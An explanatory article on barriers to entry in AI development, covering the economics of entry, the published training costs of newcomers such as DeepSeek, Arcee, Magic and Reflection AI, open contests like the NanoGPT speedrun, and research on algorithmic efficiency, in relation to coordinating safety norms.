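# Low barriers to entry in AI: newcomers, the pace of progress and the coordination of safety norms

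## What it takes to enter AI development

Barriers to entry in artificial intelligence (AI) are the costs and shortages that a new team or company must overcome to build a system that competes with existing ones. Published research, free models and cheaper computing have repeatedly helped small teams and young companies contribute notable methods to machine learning or come close to the best systems within months. AI safety researchers care about this because the number of capable developers affects how hard it is to agree on precautions. Five companies can in principle agree on a common standard for testing a dangerous system before release, but two hundred would find that much harder, and a single company that refused to follow the standard might be enough to undermine it.

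The *frontier* is the level of the most capable AI systems publicly known at a given date, and a *leader* is a developer whose systems set it. A *newcomer* is a team or company that was not a developer of frontier systems when it began the work in question. A start-up with two billion dollars from investors is a newcomer if it has no earlier frontier system, and so are three graduate students with a rented computer, though the two groups face mostly different obstacles.

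### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. It takes in text as tokens (words and pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

The first stage is pretraining, in which the developer runs text through the network. At each position, the training software compares the network's prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts every weight slightly to make that token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the network has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of these help it predict the next token.

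Compute, the computing work that training takes, is the easiest input to put a number on. Developers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and a common rule of thumb for pretraining is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For each token, the machine spends roughly two operations per parameter on the prediction and four on working out the corrections. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take about 500 years over it. Ten thousand such chips would take 18 days, and at an assumed rent of two dollars per chip-hour the bill would come to just under nine million dollars.

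That sum covers one successful training run. The developer first needs cleaned text, many smaller experiments to choose the settings, and engineers who can keep ten thousand chips working together when some fail. Better methods lower the cost because they need less compute to reach a given level of performance, a property called algorithmic efficiency.

A freshly pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further on questions paired with good answers. Hired experts write some of these examples, and a stronger model generates others, a practice known as distillation. This training works the same way as pretraining and usually needs far less compute, but good examples are in short supply.

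In reinforcement learning, or training by reward, the model makes several attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can be a second model that imitates human preferences, or a simple program that checks whether code runs or a sum is right. This method requires many tasks with reliable graders. It can also require a lot of compute, because the model has to generate every attempt in full.

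Some developers publish the weights of their trained models. Anyone can download and run such an *open-weight model*, and can usually train it further, so a newcomer can avoid the cost of pretraining and start with the later stages of training.

### Two meanings of "barrier"

Economists have never agreed on what a barrier to entry is. McAfee and Mialon (2004), in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, trace the disagreement to two definitions. Joe Bain (1956) defined a barrier as an advantage of established firms over potential entrants, shown by their ability to keep prices persistently above the competitive level without attracting new firms. George Stigler (1968) objected and defined it as a cost that entrants must bear but established firms do not.

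Suppose the leader spent a billion dollars developing its model, and a newcomer would have to spend the same to compete. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, describes AI systems as expensive to develop and cheap to replicate, so the development cost per customer depends heavily on the number of customers. A leader with a hundred million users needs ten dollars from each to recover the billion, while a newcomer with one million users needs a thousand. If that risk deters newcomers and lets the leader keep prices high for years, Bain would call the billion dollars a barrier to entry. Stigler would not, provided that both firms have access to the same technology, because both face the same cost. He would see a barrier if the leader had collected its training text from the web for free and publishers had since begun to charge newcomers for it.

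American courts have disagreed about what counts as a barrier to entry. McAfee and Mialon cite a 1984 case against AT&T in which the court treated the need for large capital outlays as an important barrier, and a 1986 case in which another court applied Stigler's definition and found no barriers in the insurance industry.

McAfee, Mialon and Michael Williams developed an idea that may be more useful for AI, which is that a cost can matter because it delays entry, even if entrants get in eventually. They point out that sunk costs and uncertainty reinforce each other. Nobody can resell a failed training run, so a cautious newcomer has reason to wait until it becomes clearer which approaches work. Stigler's definition misses this delay because it concerns the long run. But if entry is delayed by a year, only the leaders have a given capability during that year, which greatly helps anyone trying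 to prepare safeguards. A *barrier to entry* can therefore be defined broadly as any cost, or any lack of compute, data, know-how, staff or customers, that a newcomer must overcome to build a competitive system.

### Three achievements that people confuse

The barriers to entry depend on what the newcomer is trying to do, and people who argue about how high they are often have different tasks in mind.

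The most modest way to enter AI development is to contribute one useful method. A doctoral student with an idea for a better training procedure can try it on a small model with a few chips in a few days, so the main barrier is skill. But the student lacks the compute to find out whether the gain holds in a model a thousand times larger. Success also doesn't make the student a competitor, because once the paper is out, leading developers can use the method too, on many more chips.

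Matching last year's frontier is a bigger job, but the level of performance to reach is fixed and the cost of reaching it falls. If each year better methods halve the compute needed and the price of compute drops by a quarter, a result that cost $100 million would cost $37.5 million a year later and about $14 million the year after that. The newcomer also knows that the result is possible, which spares it many dead ends. It still needs capital and experienced staff, though less of both than the pioneer did.

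A developer that wants to lead today's frontier has no finished system to imitate, so it has to pay for the experiments that fail. It must also keep spending because its rivals do, which requires either steady revenue from customers or very patient investors.

People often treat evidence for one of these as evidence for another. A newcomer that reproduces a year-old system at a twentieth of the original cost has shown that old capabilities become cheap, but not that it could have built that system a year earlier or that it can build the next one.

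### Where the worry comes from

The idea that cheap technology puts catastrophe within more people's reach is older than language models. Its best-known slogan is "Moore's Law of Mad Science": the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. The name refers to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Commenters on the security blog Schneier on Security (2015) were skeptical. One wrote that they could probably learn from the internet how to build a nuclear bomb but could not get the materials.

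Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argues in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that people need less understanding to build AI as hardware improves. Natural selection is his limiting case, since it produced human intelligence with no understanding at all, through an enormous amount of trial and error. He also argues that more computing power gives no obvious help in making an AI *friendly*, his word for an AI with reliably benign aims. If both claims hold, better hardware makes it easier to build AI without making it friendly, which is the outcome to avoid. The ingredients of AI are also harder to restrict than plutonium, which a government can guard, because they are already in watches, phones and dishwashers.

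This last point has not held up well, since no one trains a leading language model on the kind of chips found in dishwashers. Thousands of people know the methods in outline. The leaders differ largely in having buildings full of specialised processors, which are much more like the big, visible facilities that Yudkowsky thought AI would not need. His premise about understanding has held up better. In the 2006 draft of the chapter, he imagined researchers who accumulate working algorithms without deeply understanding how the combination works, but still expect the result to be friendly. Pretraining fits the first half of that description quite well.

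He also hedged, writing that Moore's law would make unfriendly AI easier but not easy, and that he expected the first success to come only after enormous effort. He put little faith in limits on supercomputers, because laptops eventually become as powerful as earlier supercomputers. In a later interview with Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he doubted that any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long on a planet already full of computers.

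In the same chapter, Yudkowsky sorts plans for reducing risk by how many people must cooperate. He considers plans that need everyone unworkable, because a single defector ruins them. Plans that need only a majority can succeed after decades of effort, but only if no lone defector can cause a global catastrophe. He therefore favoured a concentrated effort by one capable group to get the first powerful AI right.

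In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, Asya Bergal (2020) moves the argument from hardware to software. She considers a future in which very many people can build unsafe artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities) before anyone can build a safe one. She thinks this is particularly likely if safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI and if software, rather than compute, limits progress. It would also be more likely if individuals' access to compute grew quickly while unsafe AGI proved the more straightforward extension of existing techniques, and if organisations could not keep their software secret for long. She extrapolates from machine learning as she saw it in 2020, when large organisations made most of the advances and smaller teams followed closely, reproducing impressive results with far fewer resources. A strong custom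 of openness spread the knowledge, and secrecy made it harder to recruit talented people.

Bergal was not sure that her scenario differed from the ones people already discussed, or that they had neglected it, and she asked readers whether it was worth taking seriously.

One commenter replied to Bergal that a few developers will be able to build AGI before many can, and that one of those few will probably do it, after which matters will get much better or much worse very quickly. Another thought that capable developers might hold back. If each of them builds an unsafe AGI with probability 0.01, such a system should appear when about a hundred have the ability. If the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of n developers goes ahead is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which passes one half at 69 developers and reaches 63% at a hundred. If the probability is 0.5, two developers are enough for a 75%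 chance. The disagreement therefore depends on this probability, which nobody had measured. The evidence offered was one commenter's acquaintance with two people who wanted to build AGI, one of whom claimed to be "prepared to walk over bodies" for it.

Another objection was that the cheap reproductions on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, relied on easy savings the original teams had left for others to find. Researchers' time had cost those teams more than computing, so they had little reason to economise on compute. Once compute becomes the larger expense, the pioneers will look for those savings themselves. If that is right, the pattern from which Bergal extrapolated partly reflects a period when compute bills were small.

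Oliver Sourbut, a computer scientist, argued in 2025 that much of the know-how for AGI may already be widespread, because compute keeps getting cheaper, AI techniques tend to be simple once found, and the range of plausible designs has narrowed. He reports that by 2021 he had a good sense of a plausible research path to general autonomous AI, and he holds that the rough outlines of several later advances, including reasoning models, were predictable. This is one person's recollection, and people tend to remember their good guesses. Sourbut also grants that plausible designs still need refining, and that well-resourced groups have been doing that work. In his account, most competent engineers trail the frontier only because they lack compute capital and intent, but that much compute is very expensive. His argument is much stronger for reproducing an existing system than for building the next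 one.

### From the worry to claims that evidence can test

These arguments involve three claims: that newcomers can get close to the frontier, that their entry speeds up progress, and that it makes safety norms harder to agree on and maintain. Safety norms are shared expectations about testing, releasing or pausing AI systems that developers follow without being legally required to. The claims are linked, but one can be true when another is false. A student's method can help the leading developers progress even if the student never builds a competitive model. Developers who are a year behind can also weaken a norm if last year's systems were already dangerous.

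Judging whether newcomers get close to the leaders requires dated results for both on the same tests, along with an honest account of what the newcomers spent and whose models they started from. Success stories show that newcomers can get close, but not how often they do, because teams that fail seldom report their failures.

A newcomer's effect on the pace of progress is harder to establish, because it requires estimating what would have happened if the newcomer had stayed out. Somebody else might have found the same method three months later, and a newcomer that hires away a leader's staff or outbids it for chips could even slow progress. Researchers can at least run controlled experiments to test whether methods that work in small models still work in large ones, and use economic models to work out how a leader should respond to a close rival.

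Game-theoretic models can show how an additional developer would weaken cooperation on safety norms, given assumptions about what each developer stands to gain and what it can observe about the others. Testing whether developers behave that way requires evidence of which ones test their systems, publish the results and keep their promises. A newcomer's poor record is weak evidence against entry unless the leading developers did better over the same period.

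## What small teams have built, and what it cost

The best-known small-team success in machine learning is AlexNet, a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered in the annual ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. They trained its 60 million parameters in five to six days on two video-game graphics cards, which sold for about $500 each. Allowed five guesses per photograph, AlexNet missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Within a few years most of the field had switched to neural networks.

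Three people could build a leading AI model, AlexNet, in 2012 partly because training it took only about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A competitive language model now takes several million times as much, so the recent cases mostly involve companies. Much of the argument over these cases is about how to count their costs.

### DeepSeek's published sums

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its model V3 in December 2024. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. As a rule of thumb, training compute is six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3's pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

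The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the computing time for each stage of training. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and the later stages of training took only 5,000. The report estimates the cost at $5.576 million by multiplying the total of 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

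The chip-hours are believable, because dividing the pretraining compute by them gives about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, an ordinary rate for this hardware. The whole job would take about eight weeks on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips.

In January 2025 the company followed with R1, a reasoning model that it made by training V3's base model further, largely through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did not publish R1's training cost until that September, when the peer-reviewed version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), came out. The company used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, a forerunner that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Producing example answers took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total was about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour. That excludes the roughly $6 million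 spent on the base model, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes.

### What the sums leave out

DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million for V3 explicitly excludes the company's earlier research and its ablations, which are trial runs in which researchers change one part of a design to see whether it matters. Its $294,000 figure for R1 also omits preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model. The newsletter Interconnects, in *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, objected to how the public had read the V3 figure. It added that only three to five other laboratories had done engineering of this kind well, so a company with the same budget and weaker engineers would have built a weaker model. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, outside estimates of V3's true cost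 run from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, and so wide a range suggests that they are mostly guesses.

Magic, a small company that builds coding models, has published figures that give a better idea of the missing compute. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) prices the company's best training run at about $4 million and lists the compute of its three earlier full-size models, which together took 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times as much as the best run. Magic also tested each proposed change by training three models across a hundredfold range of compute, and every few weeks it trained a model at a tenth of full size. If DeepSeek's earlier work stood in the same ratio to its final run, compute alone would have cost it about $28 million. This extrapolates from one company to another, and the true ratio could easily be half or double.

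The cost of DeepSeek's final training run does not include staff. Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that research staff may account for 30% to 50% of the cost of training a model. By that estimate, salaries would raise the total to between $8 million and $11 million, even if the final run had been DeepSeek's only other expense.

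Using rent to estimate the cost of chips is fairer than critics sometimes allow. If a chip costs $30,000 (an assumed price) and lasts four years, eight weeks of its life are worth about $1,200, while renting it for eight weeks at DeepSeek's rate of $2 an hour comes to about $2,700. But 2,048 chips at that price cost more than $60 million to buy, so before it can start, a developer needs either that money or a provider with a whole cluster to rent. High-Flyer had already bought thousands of Nvidia chips before DeepSeek existed.

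When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, visited India in June 2023, an investor asked him whether a small team there with $10 million could build something substantial. Altman answered that it was "totally hopeless" to compete with OpenAI on training foundation models (large general-purpose models), but that it was their job to try anyway. DeepSeek proved him wrong only if we count just the published costs of V3 and R1, which total $5.87 million. Salaries and experiments would very probably have used up the $10 million before the final training run was over.

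People also compared DeepSeek's figure with another of Altman's remarks. In 2023 he said that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. He gave no breakdown. As Creative Strategies points out, 30,000 chips at $3 an hour each for 50 days would cost $108 million, so he could have meant a single training run, but he could equally have meant the whole effort, including data and staff. The popular claim that DeepSeek did the same job for a twentieth of the price depends on which he meant.

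### Arcee's twenty million dollars

The figure from Arcee AI, a San Francisco company of about 30 people, is more useful because it covers nearly all costs. In January 2026 Arcee released Trinity Large, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models* quotes the company as saying it spent $20 million on compute, salaries, data, storage and operations, over six months and four models. Mint reports a budget of about the same size and adds that Arcee had raised only $50 million in its history and bet much of its remaining cash on the project. VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made, open source Trinity Large and 10T-checkpoint offer rare look* says the $20 million covered the 33-day training run alone, but Arcee's own breakdown is more credible.

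The run used 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips for a total of 1.6 million chip-hours. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, it cost $6.5 million, about a third of the total. If V3's total was also about three times the cost of its run, it would be about $17 million. That is well below the figure based on Magic's ratio, but still more than the $10 million that Altman dismissed.

Until 2025 Arcee had mostly adapted other developers' models, for which 64 chips were enough. It then pretrained its own 4.5-billion-parameter model, released it in July 2025 and set out to build one nearly a hundred times larger. Lucas Atkins, its chief technology officer, told Interconnects that the team spent about two months choosing a design from published research, favouring methods another laboratory had already used. Arcee then trained Trinity Mini, with 26 billion parameters, for about 45 days on up to 512 chips, mainly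 to find problems before they became expensive.

Arcee also had help from other companies, so a headcount of 30 leaves out a good deal of the labour. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), DatologyAI prepared all the training text, including more than eight trillion tokens that it generated with other models, mostly by rephrasing existing documents. Prime Intellect managed the chips, and its engineers are among the report's authors.

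Some of the problems appeared only at full size. The first attempts at Trinity Large suffered from an unstable router. Routers tend to favour some experts, so the training software adds a bias to each expert's score, and raises the bias of an expert that gets too few tokens. In the usual method each correction has the same size:

change in bias = γ × sign(n̄ − nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of tokens that expert i received, n̄ is the average over all experts, and γ is a fixed step. A correction that never shrinks cannot settle, because it keeps overshooting the balance point in alternate directions. The Trinity team changed the rule to

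change in bias = λ × tanh(κ × (n̄ − nᵢ) / n̄)

where λ sets the largest possible step and κ how quickly the step reaches it. This correction fades to nothing as an expert approaches its fair share. The team also averaged successive corrections to damp the noise. It made other changes at the same time, so the contribution of this one is unclear, but the final run finished without a single sudden jump in error.

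Sirovatka and colleagues also had to try successive test versions of their software to find one that worked well on the new chips, and they dealt with repeated hardware faults. By the rule of thumb, their chips averaged about 230 trillion operations a second, a third less than DeepSeek got from an older, slower chip. Part of the reason is that DeepSeek used low-precision arithmetic and Arcee did not. Atkins said the run already had so many new elements that the team did not want to add another.

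Trinity Large was useful but well short of the frontier. A preview version scored 82 on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, and 75 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Mint reports that it trails OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on many leading tests. In the summer of 2025, the team had chosen to match the base model of GLM-4.5, a Chinese open-weight model. Atkins said that a developer who needs six months to build a model cannot aim to match the best one available at the start.

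Magic makes the bolder claim that it matched the base model of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the compute, for around half a million dollars, and that its $4 million run then beat every open base model. It measured this in bits per byte, the number of bits needed to store each byte of unseen text using the model's predictions. On private code, Magic's model scored 0.194 and V4 Pro's base model 0.202, where lower is better. If this holds up, it is the strongest case yet against Altman's remark. But Magic has not released the model, so outsiders can't check the result, and part of the code test was Magic's own software. Predicting text well also doesn't guarantee a good product. Magic found that the base model of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra generally predicted text better than V4 Pro's, yet the finished Nemotron solved 27% of a set of competition maths problems and the finished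 V4 Pro solved 65%.

### When a newcomer is no longer small

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, two former Google DeepMind researchers, founded Reflection AI in March 2024. On 16 October 2026 the company released the weights of Beam, its first open model. Reflection AI is a newcomer, but not a small one. It has raised about $4.7 billion, according to Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026), over 90 times as much as Arcee.

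Beam's pretraining used a modest 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (23 billion active parameters trained on 23.8 trillion tokens), almost exactly as much as DeepSeek-V3's. The reinforcement learning that followed was the bigger expense. Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) reports that Reflection ran it for four weeks on about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and that the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks. That is about seven million chip-hours, nearly 50 times what DeepSeek reported for R1, on much faster chips. At an assumed four dollars per chip-hour, this stage cost about $28 million, more than Arcee's whole project.

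The resulting model was respectable but behind the best open ones. Reflection reports that Beam scored 80.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. GLM-5.2 is less than a point ahead, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reaches 90.6 and Kimi K3 88.3. On the programming test DeepSWE, Beam scored 44.4, level with GLM-5.2 and 30 points behind DeepSeek's model. GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, had already replaced it in August, as Forlini (2026) points out in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*. Reflection stresses efficiency, and claims that Beam matches GLM-5.2 on hard reasoning tests with a third to a quarter of the compute per answer. It estimated that ratio with a formula that leaves out several parts of the computation, including reading the prompt.

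Reflection's contracts are much larger. It agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029 for chips in the Colossus 2 data centre, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). That adds up to $6.3 billion, and four days of payments would cover everything Arcee did in six months. Forlini mentions a further $1 billion deal with the cloud company Nebius, and the two deals together exceed all the money Reflection has raised. However, TechWorld BD's *Reflection AI Signs Up to $6.3 Billion Compute Deal With SpaceX* (2026) reports that either side can end the SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice after the first three months. The $6.3 billion is therefore a maximum, and the firm commitment is closer to six months' payments, or $900 million.

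It makes little sense to call Reflection a small team, however few people wrote the code. Its case suggests that researchers with a strong record can raise the money to enter the field, but not that the money has become unnecessary. Olson (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Laskin has compared such models to rocket ships that take time to build.

The same caution applies to two of the strongest Chinese newcomers. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, was founded only in 2023, and Kimi K3 beats Beam comfortably on Terminal-Bench, but Alibaba has backed the company since early 2024. Xiaomi, which develops the MiMo-V2.6 models, is a large listed manufacturer of phones and cars. According to Forlini, its models are among the most used open models on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. Xiaomi was new to language models, but it already had engineers and a large income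 from other products.

The published figures for these models count very different things:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining compute | Published figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $5.576 million | All stages of the final run, at an assumed rent |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | builds on V3 | builds on V3 | $294,000 | Later training only |
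| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $20 million | Four models, with salaries and data |
| Magic's largest V5 run | undisclosed | undisclosed | 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | about $4 million | One pretraining run |
| Beam | 23 billion | 23.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10,500 chips for four weeks | Reinforcement learning only |

All of these companies finished a model. Arcee wrote that there had been no guarantee its run would work, and that it did not have "infinite retries". If the router had stayed unstable, the company might have run out of money, and few people would have heard of the attempt. Suppose five companies of Arcee's size each spend $20 million and one succeeds. Its model would appear to have cost $20 million, but investors would have spent $100 million to get it. Nobody has counted the failed attempts, so the odds of success are unknown.

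### Contests that anyone can enter

Public contests deal with some of these problems, because the organisers fix the task in advance and failed entries often leave a record. The contest that has mattered most for language models is the NanoGPT speedrun. Keller Jordan, a machine learning researcher, started it in 2024 from code that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had written to reproduce GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Contestants compete to train a small language model on a collection of web text in the shortest time, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The run ends when the model's loss on unseen text falls to 3.28, which means it gives the correct next token a probability of about 4% on average. Contestants may change the network and the training method but not the data, and they must repeat the run enough times to rule out luck.

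By January 2025, contestants had cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. At $2 per chip-hour, the original run costs $12 and a three-minute run about 80 cents, so a student can afford hundreds of attempts. Each record-holder publishes the code, and the next contestant builds on it.

Jordan's own entry of October 2024 introduced an optimizer called Muon. An optimizer is the rule that turns the measured error into changes to the weights. AdamW, the usual choice, sets the size of the change for each weight separately. Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix and works on the whole of it. It keeps a running average M of recent corrections, which linear algebra can split into separate directions of change with strengths Σ:

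M = U Σ Vᵀ

Muon discards the strengths and applies U Vᵀ, so every direction gets a step of about the same size. Otherwise, a few strong directions would dominate and the model would learn slowly from the rest. Computing U and V exactly would take too long, but a few matrix multiplications approximate U Vᵀ well enough. Muon also stores one running average per weight, while AdamW stores two.

Moonshot took up Muon within months. In July 2025 it released Kimi K2, a model trained with a version of Muon on 15.5 trillion tokens. K2 has a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as the speedrun's model, which has 124 million. Moonshot had to modify the method because certain internal values of the network grew too large under Muon. Kimi K2 then led Arcee to use Muon for the hidden layers of all three Trinity models, though it kept AdamW for the input and output layers. K2 had shown that Muon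 works at that size, but Atkins told Interconnects that using it was one of the team's bigger bets, because nobody had trained a model that large both with and without Muon to see how much it helps.

Muon is the clearest example of an outsider's cheap experiment reaching large models, but it didn't make Jordan a competitor to anyone, because it was Moonshot that had the cluster to train a large model with it. People also can't tell from the speedrun alone which of its records will be useful elsewhere, because a three-minute run rewards anything that makes a small model learn quickly at the start. Magic uses speedruns to try out ideas and reports that many improvements to tiny models don't help big ones.

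The ARC Prize offers money for solving ARC-AGI puzzles, which François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden transformation, and the solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set, came out in 2025.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau built the Tiny Recursive Model, which has seven million parameters, alone at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal. The network starts with a guess at the answer and a kind of scratchpad, updates the scratchpad several times, uses it to improve the guess, and repeats the cycle up to 16 times. It solved about 45% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 8% of ARC-AGI-2, which was better than many large language models of the time. She trained it from scratch on puzzles of this kind, without using anyone else's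 model, and it can't do anything else.

In February 2026 Johan Land, an independent developer, scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 with a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. He had the model work on each puzzle repeatedly and combined the attempts, at a cost of about $39 a puzzle. The strongest version of GPT-5.2 had scored 54.2% by itself, so Land's method added almost 19 points. The rest of the score came from OpenAI's model, on which the company had spent an unknown but very large sum, so the result does not prove that one person can match a frontier laboratory.

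Entries to the prize contest must run offline on limited hardware, so they cannot use a leading developer's paid service. The 2025 winners, two Nvidia employees, scored 24% after retraining a small open-weight model, so they still relied on someone else's pretraining.

### What happens when contestants can see each other's work

The speedrun publishes every record, while many other contests keep entries secret until the end. Comparing the two can test whether openness speeds up progress. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) covers 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks in nine domains. These include superconductors, protein structures, Formula 1 lap times and 385 AI tasks with 10,439 competing algorithms. About 5.8 million of the solutions come from Kaggle, a platform for data science contests. The data include every recorded attempt, and therefore the failures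 that company cases leave out. Poor entries remained common even late in a contest.

In every domain, records came in bursts with long gaps between them. A task that had gone a long time without a record tended to wait a long time for the next one. Yin and Wang compared the number of records with two simple theories. If every attempt were an independent draw from the same distribution, the nth attempt would be the best so far with probability 1/n, and the number of records would grow like

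1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

which gives about ten records in 10,000 attempts. If every attempt had the same fixed chance of beating the record, the number would grow in proportion to n. The real counts fell in between.

They explain the bursts with a model in which people make two kinds of attempt. A solution has many components, each with its own score. An innovator can start over and draw every score anew, or keep the best known solution and redraw one component until it improves, then move on to the next. Switching to a fresh component makes further records easier for a while, which produces the bursts. The number of records in the model grows roughly as n / ln n, whatever the mix of the two kinds of attempt, as long as some are incremental.

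Incremental attempts require access to the best known solution, so the model predicts that secrecy slows progress. Yin and Wang tested this on 45,914 entries to 19 programming contests, whose problems have no known fast exact solution. In the early contests, everyone could see every entry. Later contests hid entries for the first two days, then made them visible. Over comparable intervals, the open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as the closed ones. Records also came faster within a single contest once the organisers made entries visible.

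However, these are counts of records, and the study does not include their sizes. When anyone can copy the leading program and adjust one number, small records are very easy to set, so 2.3 times as many records could mean much less than 2.3 times as much progress. The contests were also not about AI. Yin and Wang expect open AI development to accumulate advances faster for the same reason, but this is a prediction from their model. Their AI data show the general pattern of records and do not compare open and closed periods.

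They also found that when entries were secret, current record-holders kept improving on their own solutions at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's chance of a record fell roughly in proportion to 1/n. That fits the idea that a leader can keep refining its private methods while its rivals have to beat something they can't see. But nobody assigned the lead at random, and record-holders are presumably better contestants on average, so some of their advantage is probably skill.

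## Experiments on whether small-scale discoveries work in large models

Suppose a small team finds an idea that halves the compute needed for a small model. The idea may also halve the compute for a large model, which would make it valuable to everyone. It may save nothing in a large model, or it may save far more, so that most of the benefit goes to whoever has the most chips. The optimizer Muon carried over from the NanoGPT speedrun to models thousands of times larger, but one success is little evidence of how often small-scale discoveries work in large models.

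Researchers express such savings as a *compute-equivalent gain*, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given level of performance divided by the compute the new method needs to reach it. A *scale-dependent improvement* is a change of method whose gain grows with compute.

### Accounting for a 22,000-fold gain

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of published language models and estimated that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace that reduction to particular inventions.

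Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations on a tiny Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the network design behind nearly all current language models. They swapped modern parts for older ones and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That is a very low bar, since a model with this loss gives the correct next token a probability of about half a percent.

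Most of the modern parts helped only a little. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from moving the layers that rescale the network's internal values. Replacing an older optimizer with AdamW gave a 1.67-fold gain, a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function gave 1.17-fold. Different schedules for reducing the size of the training steps made less than a 5% difference.

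The gains also overlapped. The older design in the comparison was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, gives a predicted total of 21.7-fold. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the complete modern model with an LSTM, the gain was only 7.9-fold. Their explanation is that an old part works worse in a new design than it did in its own, so testing the parts separately exaggerates each part's contribution.

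Some inventions are hard to test in tiny models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates for these from earlier papers. The estimated gains were about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, up to 3-fold for better training text and about 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens, which multiply to a little under 10-fold. Together with the gains from the ablations, they explain about 76-fold and leave a factor of 290 unexplained.

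They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to 29 million for the largest Transformer. For each design they fitted a curve of the form

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C the training compute and A a constant. No model can predict text perfectly, and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that remains however good the model is. The exponent α describes how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. It came out at 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A "retro" Transformer with four older parts scored 0.089, so those parts made little difference to the slope.

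### How a small difference in slope becomes a large gain

Suppose designs A and B perform equally well at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but A's avoidable loss halves with every thousandfold increase in compute, and B's halves with every hundredfold increase.

| Compute B uses | Avoidable loss remaining | Compute A needs to match it | B's gain over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | all | 10¹⁵ FLOP | 1 |
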